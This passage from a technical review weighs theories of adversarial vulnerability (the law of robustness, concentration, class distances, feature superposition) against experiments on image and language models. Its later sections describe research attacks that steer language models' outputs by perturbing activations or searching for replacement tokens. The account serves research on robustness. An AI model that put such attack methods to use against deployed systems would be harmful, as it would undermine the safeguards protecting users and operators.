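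The experiment also compares only one network of each kind, and the two may differ in more than their labels, for example in the size of their weights. The result agrees in direction with Sanyal and colleagues' experiments on partial label noise, which used small perturbations, but the size of the effect could depend on the training run. *Neural Network Memorization Dissection* (Gu and Tresp, 2019) compared what different networks had learned and concluded that networks have "One way to Learn and N ways to Memorize". If so, networks trained on random labels should vary more from run to run than networks trained on true ones, and a reliable comparison would need several of each.

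## How well do the predictions hold for real images with their true labels?

An image mostly determines its true label, and photographs of different classes usually look different. Predictions derived from coin-flip labels or evenly spread inputs may therefore fail for real images. Researchers have compared real images with predictions about the size of a robust network, the distance between images with different labels, and the distance from a typical image to the nearest error.

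### Network size on MNIST and ImageNet

The law of robustness implies that fitting n noisy labels smoothly in d dimensions takes about nd parameters. Bubeck and Sellke compared this figure with experiments by Madry and colleagues, who adversarially trained networks of different sizes on the 60,000 MNIST images. Accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to about 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million.

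Bubeck and Sellke used an effective dimension for d, which is the number of directions in which the images really vary. If that number is between 15 and 150, the law gives roughly 1 to 10 million parameters. The law comes closer than the older rule of one parameter per label, which gives only 60,000.

The answer also depends on the noise level σ². Bubeck and Sellke suggest treating it as the error of a good classifier, a couple of percent for MNIST, but their estimate of nd leaves it out. For an exact fit, the bound is L ≥ σ√(nd/p), so a slope of 1 requires about σ²nd parameters. If 2% of labels are wrong, σ² is 0.078 and the requirement falls from nd to about nd/13. The table shows the requirement with and without σ², omitting the theorem's constants and logarithms.

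| Training images | Effective dimension | Parameters, coin-flip labels | Parameters, 2% wrong labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, 60,000 | 15 | 900,000 | 71,000 |
| MNIST, 60,000 | 150 | 9 million | 710,000 |
| MNIST, 60,000 | 784 | 47 million | 3.7 million |
| ImageNet, 14 million | 40 | 560 million | 44 million |
| ImageNet, 14 million | 2,000 | 28 billion | 2.2 billion |

The predicted sizes for MNIST range from 71,000 to 47 million, and the sizes that worked lie in the middle. Many other sizes would also have fit a range this wide, so the comparison neither confirms nor contradicts the law.

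For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke assumed an effective dimension about a hundred times smaller than the number of pixel values and estimated that a robust model would need 10 to 100 billion parameters. Robustly trained ImageNet networks had 100 million to 1 billion at the time, so Bubeck and Sellke suggested that robust ImageNet models might not exist yet because the networks were too small. But they also cite an estimate of about 40 for ImageNet's dimension, which lowers the requirement to 560 million parameters, within the range of existing networks. The version of ImageNet that most classifiers train on has about 1.2 million images, which lowers the requirement by another factor of 12.

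Even with the right n, d and σ², the comparison would be indirect, because the law relates training error to the steepest Euclidean slope, while Madry and colleagues measured accuracy on new images under L∞ attacks.

### How many dimensions do images have?

Estimates of the effective dimension vary because they measure different things. The participation ratio counts the directions that carry much of the variance. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the principal components, it equals

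(Σλⱼ)²/Σλⱼ².

The first measure is exactly 10 when the data vary equally in ten directions and not at all in any others. Nearest-neighbour methods estimate how many independent ways there are to move from one image to a similar one. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* reports about 10 by the first measure and 20 by the second for the images in a CIFAR-10 class. For larger photographs of scenes such as bedrooms, the values are about 20 and 45. Nearest-neighbour estimates tend to be too low unless the sample is extremely large.

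These numbers may differ from the d in the law of robustness. Bubeck and Sellke point out that data on a small sphere of radius r behave as if their dimension were d/r², so a 15-dimensional set with radius 0.32 would count as about 150-dimensional, which covers the whole range they assumed for MNIST.

The same 2026 paper also measured the dimension of the region that a network assigns to each class with at least 90% confidence. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the dimension, as measured by the participation ratio, was about 3,060 out of 3,072. For a ResNet50 on ImageNet, it was over 130,000 out of 150,528. The paper proposes that adversarial examples arise because a region that extends in almost every direction passes close to every image. Among 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions were more robust.

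The proposed cause is uncertain for two reasons. First, the experimenters made the samples by changing random noise images step by step until the network was confident. If a network is fragile, a small change is enough, so the samples keep nearly all the variation of the noise. The high dimension could then be a result of fragility rather than its cause. Second, the distances in the paper's geometric model are much larger than the changes made in the usual attack. The model treats a class region as a random ellipsoid, and as the ellipsoid's dimension rises to 3,072, its typical distance from a random point falls from about 22 to about 7. The usual attack on CIFAR-10 changes each pixel value by at most 8/255, a Euclidean length of at most about 1.7.

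### Measured slopes

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a large network is infeasible, so Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, bounded it from below and above. Their lower bound is the steepest gradient at any training point, and their upper bound is the product of the layers' largest stretching factors. For a ResNet50 on ImageNet, the two bounds differ by about 40 orders of magnitude, so only the lower bound is informative.

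The lower bound was checked in a two-dimensional example by sampling a million points. The bound was 136, the densest sampling gave 144, and the upper bound was 389. On ImageNet, mixtures of the images with the steepest gradients raised the estimate by less than a factor of two. These checks suggest that the lower bound is a fair guide to the slope near the data, although a deliberate search for steep points might find much steeper ones.

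They then trained convolutional networks of increasing width on CIFAR-100. The slope rose until the networks were just large enough to fit the training set, then fell as they grew wider. This agrees with the law, which applies only to networks that fit the labels and allows smoother fits as the number of parameters grows.

Label noise also had the expected effect when Khromov and Singh shuffled between 0% and 100% of the CIFAR-10 labels. At a given width, the network's slope rose with the share of shuffled labels as long as the network could fit them, and fell once it could not. A network that cannot fit random labels does best by giving nearly the same output everywhere, which makes it smooth. The widest networks fitted random labels more smoothly than narrower ones.

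The results on real images therefore match the direction of the law's predictions, but they don't establish the rate, because a falling curve does not show that the slope shrinks like 1/√p. Most of these networks were also trained with the cross-entropy loss, which keeps rewarding larger outputs. Doubling all the outputs doubles the slope but leaves the margin unchanged. Khromov and Singh report similar trends with the squared loss, whose targets are fixed, so growing outputs probably don't fully explain them.

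Their results are also evidence against treating trained networks as random ones. On a simplified one-dimensional version of MNIST, training multiplied the measured slope by 63 in a network with 256 neurons per hidden layer and by 40 in one with 65,536, so little of the final slope came from the initial weights, even in the very wide network.

### Larger networks or more images?

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how robustness on CIFAR-10 improves with scale. They adversarially trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic images, and fitted the loss with

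A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of images. The constant E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both, and it depends on the quality of the synthetic images.

Their best network, trained on 300 million images, correctly classified 74% of test images under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, with changes of up to 8/255. The previous best was 71%. According to the fitted formula, accuracy levels off near 90%, and reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the GPUs they considered.

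With good synthetic images, the most efficient way to use more computing power was to increase the number of parameters and the number of images at roughly the same rate. This is consistent with the law of robustness, in which the number of parameters is also proportional to the number of examples, but the pattern is not specific to robustness. Bartoldson and colleagues note that language models trained without any attack follow it too.

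The law gives a necessary but not sufficient number of parameters, and CIFAR-10 networks seem to meet it. Even if every pixel value counts as a dimension, the law requires 154 million parameters for the original 50,000 training images, about half as many as the largest network in that study has.

Prach and Lampert (2024) give more direct evidence in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*. They built networks whose Lipschitz constant cannot exceed 1. After 3,000 passes through the unaltered CIFAR-10 training set, one network classified almost every training image correctly with a guaranteed margin of 1. The network was therefore large enough to fit the training set smoothly, but it did much worse on test images at every perturbation size.

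The number of training images made more difference. Each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set raised the share of test images with a guaranteed margin of 0.14 by about 5 percentage points. Training longer on the same images helped less. The restricted architecture did not prevent good results on new images, since the same design reached 93.2% ordinary accuracy with one loss function and 61.7% guaranteed robust accuracy with another.

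This matches Schmidt and colleagues' prediction that robustness needs more examples than accuracy. It does not test their √d rate, which would require changing the data's dimension while keeping everything else the same.

On ImageNet, *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that a tenfold increase in parameters lowers the average success rate of attacks by about 13 percentage points. That average covers random perturbations, masks, inserted objects, corrupted photographs and artistic renditions. Resistance to random noise is weak evidence of resistance to a deliberate attack, so the trend is a poor test of the law.

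### Coin-flip labels with a small clue

Prach and Lampert use a variant of the random-label model, in which the labels are predictable, to explain why more images are needed. Each input has d coordinates. The first d − 1 are each +1 or −1 at random, and one coin flip for each combination of these values decides its class. The last coordinate has a tiny magnitude δ and the same sign as the class.

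1. A classifier that reads the sign of the last coordinate is always right.
2. A robust classifier also exists. It rounds the first d − 1 coordinates to +1 or −1 and looks up the class in a table, which undoes any perturbation shorter than 1.
3. An attacker can erase the last coordinate with a change of size δ. A learner then has to know the table, and the training set reveals only the entries for combinations it contains.

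With 50,000 training examples, Prach and Lampert set d to 23, which gives about 4.2 million combinations. The training set covers at most 1.2% of them, so every learning algorithm has an average error under attack of at least 49.4%. The number of examples needed for robustness grows exponentially with d, whereas it grows as √d in the model of Schmidt and colleagues.

CIFAR-10 images do contain small clues to their labels, even though the labels are not random. Prach and Lampert split the images into principal components, ordered from largest to smallest variance, and trained an ordinary network on some of the components at a time.

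| Components kept | Share of the variance | Test accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 16 | 72% | 43% |
| 513 to 3,072 | 2% | 85% |
| 2,049 to 3,072 | 0.02% | 39% |
| 1 to 16 and 513 to 3,072 | 74% | 86% |

The 16 largest components were enough to fit at least 99% of the training labels but helped little with new images. The components with 2% of the variance were far more useful for those. When the training images contained only these two groups of components, the ordinary network still reached 86% accuracy on test images, while a robust one reached only 35%.

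This confirms the assumption, shared by several of the models, that classifiers can be accurate by using directions in which the inputs hardly vary. It also shows why a low effective dimension can mislead, since an estimate of 10 or 20 describes where most of the variance lies, but a network can get most of its accuracy from the other 3,000 directions.

### How far apart are real classes?

Random labels often give neighbouring points different classes. If real images of different classes were as close together, no classifier could be both accurate and robust. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the L∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image of another class, using datasets including SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (a subset of the ImageNet classes).

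| Data | Smallest distance, test to training images | Smallest distance, training images | Usual attack size | Training distance divided by attack size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 | 36 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 | 7.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 | 6.8 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 | 3.0 |

(Yang and colleagues set aside a handful of duplicate images with conflicting labels and very noisy images.)

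All of these distances are more than twice the attack size. Newer ImageNet tests often allow larger changes, such as 4/255 (about 0.016) in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), but 0.18 is still more than ten times that.

Yang and colleagues prove that a perfect classifier exists when classes are this far apart. If any two possible inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart, the classifier can assign each input to the class with the nearest member. An attack smaller than r leaves the input less than r from its own class and more than r from every other, so it cannot change the assigned class. The score for each class is the input's distance to that class divided by r, which has a Lipschitz constant of 1/r.

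This contradicts the idea that overlapping classes make robust errors unavoidable on these data sets. But it distinguishes real labels from random ones less clearly than it seems to. The L∞ distance between two photographs is the largest of thousands of pixel differences, so it is rarely small, even when both belong to the same class. If someone shuffled the labels, the smallest distance between classes would probably remain well above the attack size unless the set contained near-duplicates.

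The theorem also assumes that we know every possible member of each class. A new photograph may be far from all training images of other classes and even farther from those of its own. Prach and Lampert show that classifying an image by its nearest training image is reliable under attack if there are at least 37·⌈1/δ⌉ᵈ examples, where δ is the achievable L∞ margin and d is the number of dimensions. For δ = 0.1 and only 20 dimensions, that is 3.7 × 10²¹ examples.

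Yang and colleagues found that the methods that produced the most robust networks also had large gaps between training and test accuracy. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, narrowed the gap for two of these methods and improved accuracy with and without an attack. This again suggests that a robust classifier exists but is hard to learn from a limited number of images.

#### Medical images

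Some real classes are closer together than others. Konz and Mazurowski (2024), in *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization*, compared seven sets of medical scans with four common image sets, including MNIST and CIFAR-10. They define label sharpness as the largest value of

|yⱼ − yₖ|/‖xⱼ − xₖ‖

over pairs from a sample of 1,000 images with labels 0 and 1. It is therefore one divided by the smallest distance between two images with different labels.

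Label sharpness was typically about 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ for the medical sets and 1 × 10⁻⁴ for the others, so the closest images with different labels were about 2.5 times as close in the medical sets. This makes sense, because a small tumour can change the label of a scan that otherwise looks healthy. (Only the ratio is easy to interpret. A value of 10⁻⁴ means a distance of 10,000, but two colour images of 224 by 224 pixels with values from 0 to 1 can be at most 388 apart.)

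Konz and Mazurowski derived a lower bound on robustness that is inversely proportional to label sharpness when the training set is large. They trained six networks on each of 11 data sets and attacked them with a single gradient step. The increase in loss correlated positively with label sharpness for all 24 combinations of network and attack size, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.77. With 11 data sets, a correlation below about 0.6 can easily arise by chance, and only about a third of the correlations were higher than that.

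Random-label models predict more vulnerability where similar inputs have different labels, and the evidence points that way. The evidence is weak, though, because medical scans differ from everyday photographs in many other ways, and an attack that takes a single gradient step can miss nearby adversarial examples.

Intrinsic dimension did not separate the two groups, since both included datasets with low and high values. In the scaling law for ordinary test loss, the loss is proportional to the sharpness times N^(−1/d), where N is the number of training images and d is the intrinsic dimension. With d = 15, quadrupling the training set lowers the predicted loss by only 9%. The bound on robustness does not depend on d in this way.

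### Does every error set lie close to most images?

Another explanation of fragility does not assume random labels or weights. If the inputs are spread evenly enough over a high-dimensional space, any set of errors that is not extremely small lies close to almost every input. This property is called concentration, and isoperimetry expresses the same geometric fact for smooth functions.

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied two classes on spheres with the same centre, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3. If a classifier gets a share μ of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about

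Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√d,

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard Gaussian distribution function. The argument has two steps:

1. Among all error sets of a given size, a cap around one pole is farthest from the other points on average. This is a known isoperimetric inequality.
2. Each coordinate of a random point is approximately Gaussian with standard deviation 1/√d. A cap containing 1% of the sphere therefore starts at a height of only 2.33/√d above the equator, and almost all points lie near the equator or on the cap's side of it.

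With d = 500 and an error rate of 1%, the average point is within about 0.10 of an error, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

Gilmer and colleagues trained a ReLU network on 50 million such points. It made no mistakes on 20 million new points, but an attack that stayed on the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18. At an error rate of one in 10 million, the bound is 0.23. Across 60 networks of three types, the distance measured for each network was always close to the best possible for its error rate.

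On this data set, a model can become much more robust only by making far fewer errors. This is possible, since a network that squares its hidden sums learned a perfect boundary from 50 million examples. After training on one million examples, the network had an estimated error rate below one in 10 billion, but most of the 500 numbers that define its boundary were outside the correct range.

#### Concentration in MNIST and CIFAR-10

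Real images vary more in some directions than in others, so an error set can be placed far from most of them. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical error set containing the 1% of images at one end of the direction with the largest variance. The average distance from an image to this set was 6.59, compared with only 1.3 to the errors of a convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7%. Concentration therefore cannot explain why the network was that fragile, since a set of errors of about the same size could be five times as far away.

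A similar calculation is possible for CIFAR-10. The pixel values have a standard deviation of about 0.25, and the 16 largest principal components hold 72% of the variance, so the largest one has a standard deviation of at least 2.9. An attack of 8/255 per pixel value can move an image by at most 1.7 in that direction. If the images are roughly Gaussian along it and the errors are the 5% at one end, the attack brings about 15% of images within reach of an error. The best network of Bartoldson and colleagues failed on 26% under attack. Concentration alone therefore cannot force an error rate that high on a classifier with 95% ordinary accuracy. Yang and colleagues also cite other researchers' calculations that the unavoidable error on standard image sets is zero at typical attack sizes.

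However, these constructed error sets are unrealistic. They select images by a single broad pattern, such as overall brightness, and most of the selected images are easy to classify. Real classifiers are more likely to fail on images with uncertain labels, which tend to resemble members of other classes. If the error set has to include such images, more images may lie close to an error than these calculations suggest.

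Uncertain labels also affect how we should count failures. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people images that AutoAttack had changed to fool their best network, and estimated from this small study that about 10% of attacked test images no longer fit their original labels. Human accuracy under the attack would then be about 90%, close to the limit in their scaling formula. By that estimate, up to 10 of the network's 26 percentage points of error may come from images whose class changed. The other 16 or more points come from adversarial examples in the strict sense, which neither concentration nor ambiguous labels explain.

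In their MNIST test, Gilmer and colleagues also cut off a second set of images along a direction with little variance. The set contained 0.01% of the data, but the average image was only 0.084 away from it. This suggests looking for the missing explanation in directions along which images hardly vary, because an error set that extends along them can be tiny and still lie close to most images. Prach and Lampert's experiment shows that ordinary networks get much of their accuracy from such directions.

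## How well do the predictions hold for text and language models?

The theorems about small perturbations require a distance between inputs. Images have a natural one, because each pixel can change by as little as one step in 256. A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, with no intermediate values between them. To apply the theory, researchers have to use the vectors that represent tokens inside the model.

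### How text differs from images

The first layer of a language model replaces each token with its embedding, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. Later layers turn the embeddings into further vectors, called activations. Embeddings and activations can be changed slightly, but a person typing text can produce only the embeddings of actual tokens. Changing a single token can also change the true class. For example, replacing "good" with "bad" may reverse the meaning of a film review.

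Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, points out that some systems insert retrieved documents or images directly into the model as activations, so an attacker who controls those documents or images can partly control the activations without typing anything.

Language models also have many more possible outputs than image classifiers. Specifying one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes takes about 10 bits. Specifying one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 16 bits, and an exact continuation of 100 tokens takes about 1,560. An attacker who wants a particular text therefore needs far more control than one who only wants a wrong label.

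Embeddings are also unevenly spread over directions. *Sticking to the Mean* (2025) reports average cosines of 0.76 and 0.73 between the vocabulary embeddings of two text embedding models, which turn passages into vectors. Cosines between random vectors in several hundred dimensions average zero and are typically a few hundredths in size. When all embeddings are scaled to length 1, their average cosine equals the squared length of their average. A cosine of 0.76 therefore means that a component common to all tokens accounts for about 76% of the squared length. Raw photographs have a similar typical cosine, about 0.78 by the earlier estimate for CIFAR-10.

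The unevenness varies between models. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) compared six recent language models and found GPT-OSS-120B about 60 times as uneven as the next most uneven. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) found uneven word representations in both BERT and Llama, which have different designs.

*Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (2025) attributes the common component to the Adam optimiser. At each training step, the correct token's embedding moves towards the model's final activation, and all the others move away from it. With plain gradient descent, these movements add up to zero, so the average embedding doesn't change. Adam rescales each movement according to that embedding's past gradients, so the movements no longer cancel and the whole vocabulary can drift in one direction.

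This drift affects robustness less than one might expect from the large cosines. A language model scores each possible next token by the inner product of its output embedding with the final activation. Adding the same vector to every output embedding changes all the scores equally, so the most likely token stays the same. The margin between two tokens depends only on the difference between their embeddings. A random-direction model of the output layer therefore only needs to describe the embeddings after subtracting their average.

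### How small overlaps add up

For language models, researchers most often use the random-direction model called superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input, such as "is written in French", and the activation is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) review this research in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. They define a set of features as being in superposition if each feature's direction overlaps with at least one other's and a single decoder can recover every feature's strength to within a stated tolerance.

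The smallest example stores two features in a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. Each feature is independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. A nonlinear decoder outputs the first feature when h is positive and the second when h is negative, so it fails only when both are present. With p = 1%, that happens in about one of every 10,000 inputs, and the decoder explains 99% of each feature's variance. A linear decoder explains only half of that variance, however rare the features are.

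Language models have many more features to store. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Llama 3 8B, which has 4,096-dimensional activations and a vocabulary of more than 128,000 tokens. If we count each token as a feature, at most 4,096 of the feature directions can be perpendicular to one another. Even the best arrangement leaves some pair with an overlap of about 1/64 (1/√m, where m is the number of dimensions).

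To read feature i, the network takes the inner product of the activation with the direction wᵢ. For directions of length 1, the result is

fᵢ + Σ fⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ),

where the sum covers all the other features. This sum is the interference. The table shows its size if every overlap is +1/64 or −1/64.

| Change in the other features | Number changed | Size of each change | Interference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
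| An ordinary input with a few features present | 50 | 1 | about 0.11 |
| Tiny changes with random signs | 128,000 | 0.0005 | about 0.003 |
| Tiny changes with signs chosen by an attacker | 128,000 | 0.0005 | 1 |

A network can remove interference of 0.11 by ignoring any reading below, say, 0.2. Each of the attacker's changes is 2,000 times smaller than the features of an ordinary input, but they all push the reading in the same direction and together make an absent feature look fully present. Their combined Euclidean length is only 0.18, whereas adding the target feature directly would take a change of length 1. With n features in m dimensions, the shortest attack is about √(m/n) times as long as it would be if all the feature directions were perpendicular.

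An attacker gains this advantage only by changing the features before the network compresses them into m dimensions. Perturbing the activation changes the reading by at most the length of the perturbation, however many directions overlap. An attacker who can change only the text cannot carry out the attack in the table either, because they cannot add 0.0005 of a token. They would have to find words whose features interfere in the right way.

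The attack does not require random directions. Shi and colleagues give a lower bound on the total squared overlap of a set of unit vectors, and the vectors reach this bound only when they are spread evenly in a particular sense. Any less even arrangement lets an attacker cause more squared interference on average with a perturbation of the same length. The calculation for evenly spread directions is therefore close to the best case for the network, as long as the features have equal lengths and the network reads them in this way.

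### Toy models of superposition

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) tested the idea on small networks that compress a list of features and then reconstruct it. Making the features rarer caused a network to store more of them per dimension. They attacked the networks with perturbations a tenth as long as the average input. Gradient-based attacks often failed because most of the ReLUs were off, so Elhage and colleagues calculated the best attack on each feature instead.

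Vulnerability to adversarial examples more than tripled as superposition formed and closely tracked the number of features per dimension. Training on attacked inputs reduced superposition, but eliminating it took perturbations with 80% of the inputs' norm. Elhage and colleagues were hesitant to say how much superposition explains adversarial examples in practice.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, by Gorton and Lewis, extends these experiments with 100 features in 20 dimensions. Across 30 networks trained on features of different rarity, vulnerability again generally rose with superposition, but it dipped when the features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. This is probably because each feature then overlaps with only one other, which leaves the attacker few features to combine.

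Rarer features also change the test inputs, so this experiment alone does not isolate superposition. Gorton and Lewis argue that this change should make the networks seem more robust, not less. They also trained networks on attacked inputs without changing how rare the features were, and these networks stored fewer features per dimension. Many were more robust than this number predicted, so the arrangement of the overlaps matters as well as how many there are.

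Stevinson and colleagues used a classification task in which the true class is always known. Each input contains evidence for k classes, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence. A linear network compresses the input to m dimensions before it scores the classes. The shortest change that moves the score from class a to class b is proportional to

Eᵀ(w_b − w_a),

where E is the matrix that compresses the input and w_a and w_b are the directions from which the network reads the two classes. Gradient-based attacks had cosines of 0.92 to 0.97 with this formula. However, a gradient attack on a linear network has to follow nearly this direction whether or not the class directions overlap, so the match does not show that overlap causes the vulnerability.

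The experiments that varied the amount of compression are more informative. With fewer dimensions than classes, attacks could change the network's answer without changing the true class. With as many dimensions as classes, the network learned perpendicular class directions, and all 1,000 attacks failed. Adding classes while keeping the number of dimensions fixed steadily lowered accuracy under attack.

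Correlations in the data also affected how the directions were arranged. When the inputs were independent, networks trained from different random starting points arranged their classes differently, and only 5% of the attacks made for one network worked on another. When neighbouring classes tended to occur together, the arrangements were almost identical, and 98% of attacks transferred. This limits the random-direction model, which assumes that the arrangement is random rather than determined by the data. Many features of real text are also correlated, because certain words and topics tend to appear together.

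### Do trained image classifiers fit this account?

Nobody knows all the features in a real network, so researchers need an indirect measure of superposition. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which approximate each activation as a combination of a few directions from a large learned list. With the same number of directions per activation, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of adversarially trained ResNet18 image classifiers more accurately than those of ordinary ones. Gorton and Lewis take this as evidence that the robust classifiers had less superposition.

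Shi and colleagues object that untested confounds limit this conclusion. For example, a robust network might discard fine image detail, which would leave less for the autoencoder to reconstruct even if the remaining features overlapped just as much. They also cite a study in which autoencoders scored almost as well as fully trained ones on several common evaluations, even though their directions had barely moved from their random starting points. Good scores on these evaluations therefore do not show that an autoencoder has found the network's own features.

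According to Shi and colleagues, Bereska and colleagues got a different result with another measure, the effective number of features, which they estimated from how evenly activity was spread across an autoencoder's directions. Adversarial training raised this number for simple tasks in networks with ample capacity and lowered it for complex tasks or small networks. The increase suggests that adversarial training does not always work by reducing superposition.

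Gorton and Lewis also counted the autoencoder directions that were active during an attack. In the last stage of ResNet18, a multi-step attack raised the average number from 126 to 351, while a single-step attack raised it only to 128. The increase under the stronger attack fits the idea that attackers combine many features. But any attack that pushes activations into an unusual region could have the same effect if the autoencoder needs more directions to describe that region.

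#### Vision transformers with a bottleneck

Stevinson and colleagues avoided autoencoders by studying the final layer of vision transformers, a common type of image network, where each class has a known direction. They inserted a bottleneck of m dimensions just before this layer and trained the networks on CIFAR-10. For each successful attack, they calculated how much the perturbation raised or lowered each class's score and compared this pattern with the one predicted from the overlaps between class directions. They left out the original and target classes because including them would have made the match look better than it was.

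The average correlation was 0.89 with a bottleneck of two dimensions and 0.16 with ten. In one example, an attack that changed the classification of an image from "truck" to "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as predicted from the overlaps. Without a bottleneck, a stronger penalty on the weights reduced the effective dimension of the activations from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

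A narrow bottleneck makes some correlation almost inevitable. Each class score is the inner product of the class direction with the bottleneck activation, so the movement of that activation determines all the score changes. With two dimensions, the movement lies in the same plane as the predicted direction, and a successful attack has to move the activation roughly towards the target class. Even a random movement towards the correct half of the plane would have an average cosine of 0.64 with the predicted direction. The measured correlation is higher, but much of it may come from the small number of dimensions.

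The networks with ten bottleneck dimensions had room for ten perpendicular class directions but were still fragile. Shi and colleagues report that robustness to attacks stayed low and roughly constant as the bottleneck's size changed, while robustness to ordinary image corruption rose and fell with accuracy. Overlap between the class directions therefore cannot be the main cause of fragility in these classifiers. Features in earlier layers may still overlap, but this experiment did not measure them. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability.

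### Are feature directions evenly spread in language models?

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, looked for evidence of superposition in how language models improve with size. If directions are evenly spread in m dimensions, their squared overlaps average 1/m. In a toy model with strong superposition, the reconstruction error came mainly from these overlaps, so doubling the width halved it. Across four families of open language models, the width-dependent part of the loss fell with an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted 1, so doubling the width removes about 47% of it instead of 50%.

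Shi and colleagues point out that this analysis treats tokens as features and examines overlaps only in the output layer, so it provides little evidence about the more abstract features that intermediate layers may store. The derivation also assumes that the toy model's learned directions are evenly spread, and other mechanisms could produce a similar exponent. Shi and colleagues suggest testing whether interference predicts how the loss changes when the width or the feature statistics change.

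Measurements of embeddings show that an even spread of directions can't be assumed. The average cosine of 0.76 in one text embedding model implies an average squared cosine of at least 0.58, hundreds of times the value for evenly spread directions in a space of several hundred dimensions. However, Liu and colleagues studied different models, and subtracting the average embedding would lower the average cosine. Shi and colleagues also cite language-model studies in which some quantities vary along curves and some concepts occupy several dimensions, so a single direction does not always describe a feature well.

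### Controlling text through activations

Fort tested how much of a language model's output an attacker can control. He added a perturbation to the embeddings of the first few tokens and adjusted it over 300 steps to make the model continue with a chosen sequence of random tokens. He measured the longest sequence that the attack could produce without error in half of its attempts.

This length grew in proportion to the number of activation dimensions the attacker controlled. Halving the number of tokens whose activations the attacker could change had the same effect as restricting the attack to a random half of the dimensions. Requiring one perturbation to work on two texts, each with its own target, also halved the length. The table gives the results for six of the eight models.

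| Model | Dimensions per token | Output tokens fixed per attacked token | Dimensions per output token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 24 | 21 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 70 | 15 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 128 | 16 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | 105 | 24 |
| Phi-1.5 | 2,048 | 78 | 26 |
| Phi-1 | 2,048 | 43 | 48 |

In Pythia-70M, putting 100 unrelated tokens between the attacked token and the output did not weaken the attack. With about 2,000 tokens in between, changing one token's activations still determined about eight output tokens.

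Fort explains adversarial vulnerability by a mismatch between the number of dimensions an attacker controls and the number needed to specify the output. Within each model, the number of output tokens the attacker can fix grows in proportion to the number of dimensions controlled, which supports this explanation. Comparisons between models support it less clearly. Pythia-1.4B, Phi-1.5 and Phi-1 have the same number of dimensions per token, but the number of output tokens an attacker can fix varies among them by a factor of three. Something besides dimension, perhaps the training data, must affect how easily an attacker can control them.

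The results also do not show that feature directions are random. The number of requirements an attacker can meet is likely to grow in proportion to the number of values they can adjust whenever those values are not redundant. Choosing a random subset of the dimensions also averages out any pattern in the model, as in the experiments on random subsets of pixels.

Fort placed no limit on the size of the perturbations and suggested size-limited attacks as future work. His experiments therefore show how much information an attacker can insert through activations, not whether a small change is enough. He also tested only models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading models.

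#### Replacing tokens

Fort also attacked Pythia-70M by replacing tokens, trying every token in the vocabulary at one position after another. Controlling one output token took about eight replaced tokens, so changing a token's activations gave about 200 times as much control as replacing the token itself.

The dimension argument predicts a larger difference than the one measured. A token carries about 15.6 bits, while its 512 activation values, stored with 16 bits each, carry 8,192 bits, or about 525 times as many. This prediction is 2.6 times the measured difference, which Fort regards as good agreement for such a simple theory. The two would match if the model used only about six of the 16 bits in each value, but the number of usable bits is unknown, so the comparison is only a rough test.

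Discrete tokens thus protect a language model by limiting an attacker's options. The protection is far from complete, because even this simple search could force the model to produce particular tokens.

### Memorising random text

Random strings are the closest equivalent of coin-flip labels for a language model, because earlier tokens give no information about the next one. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small language models on strings of 64 tokens, with each token drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities. A string contains 64 × 11 = 704 bits of information. A model that predicts the string more accurately can encode it in fewer bits, and the number of bits saved measures how much the model has memorised.

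As Morris and colleagues added more strings, the total amount memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. For example, a model with 6.9 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, or about 35,700 complete strings. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

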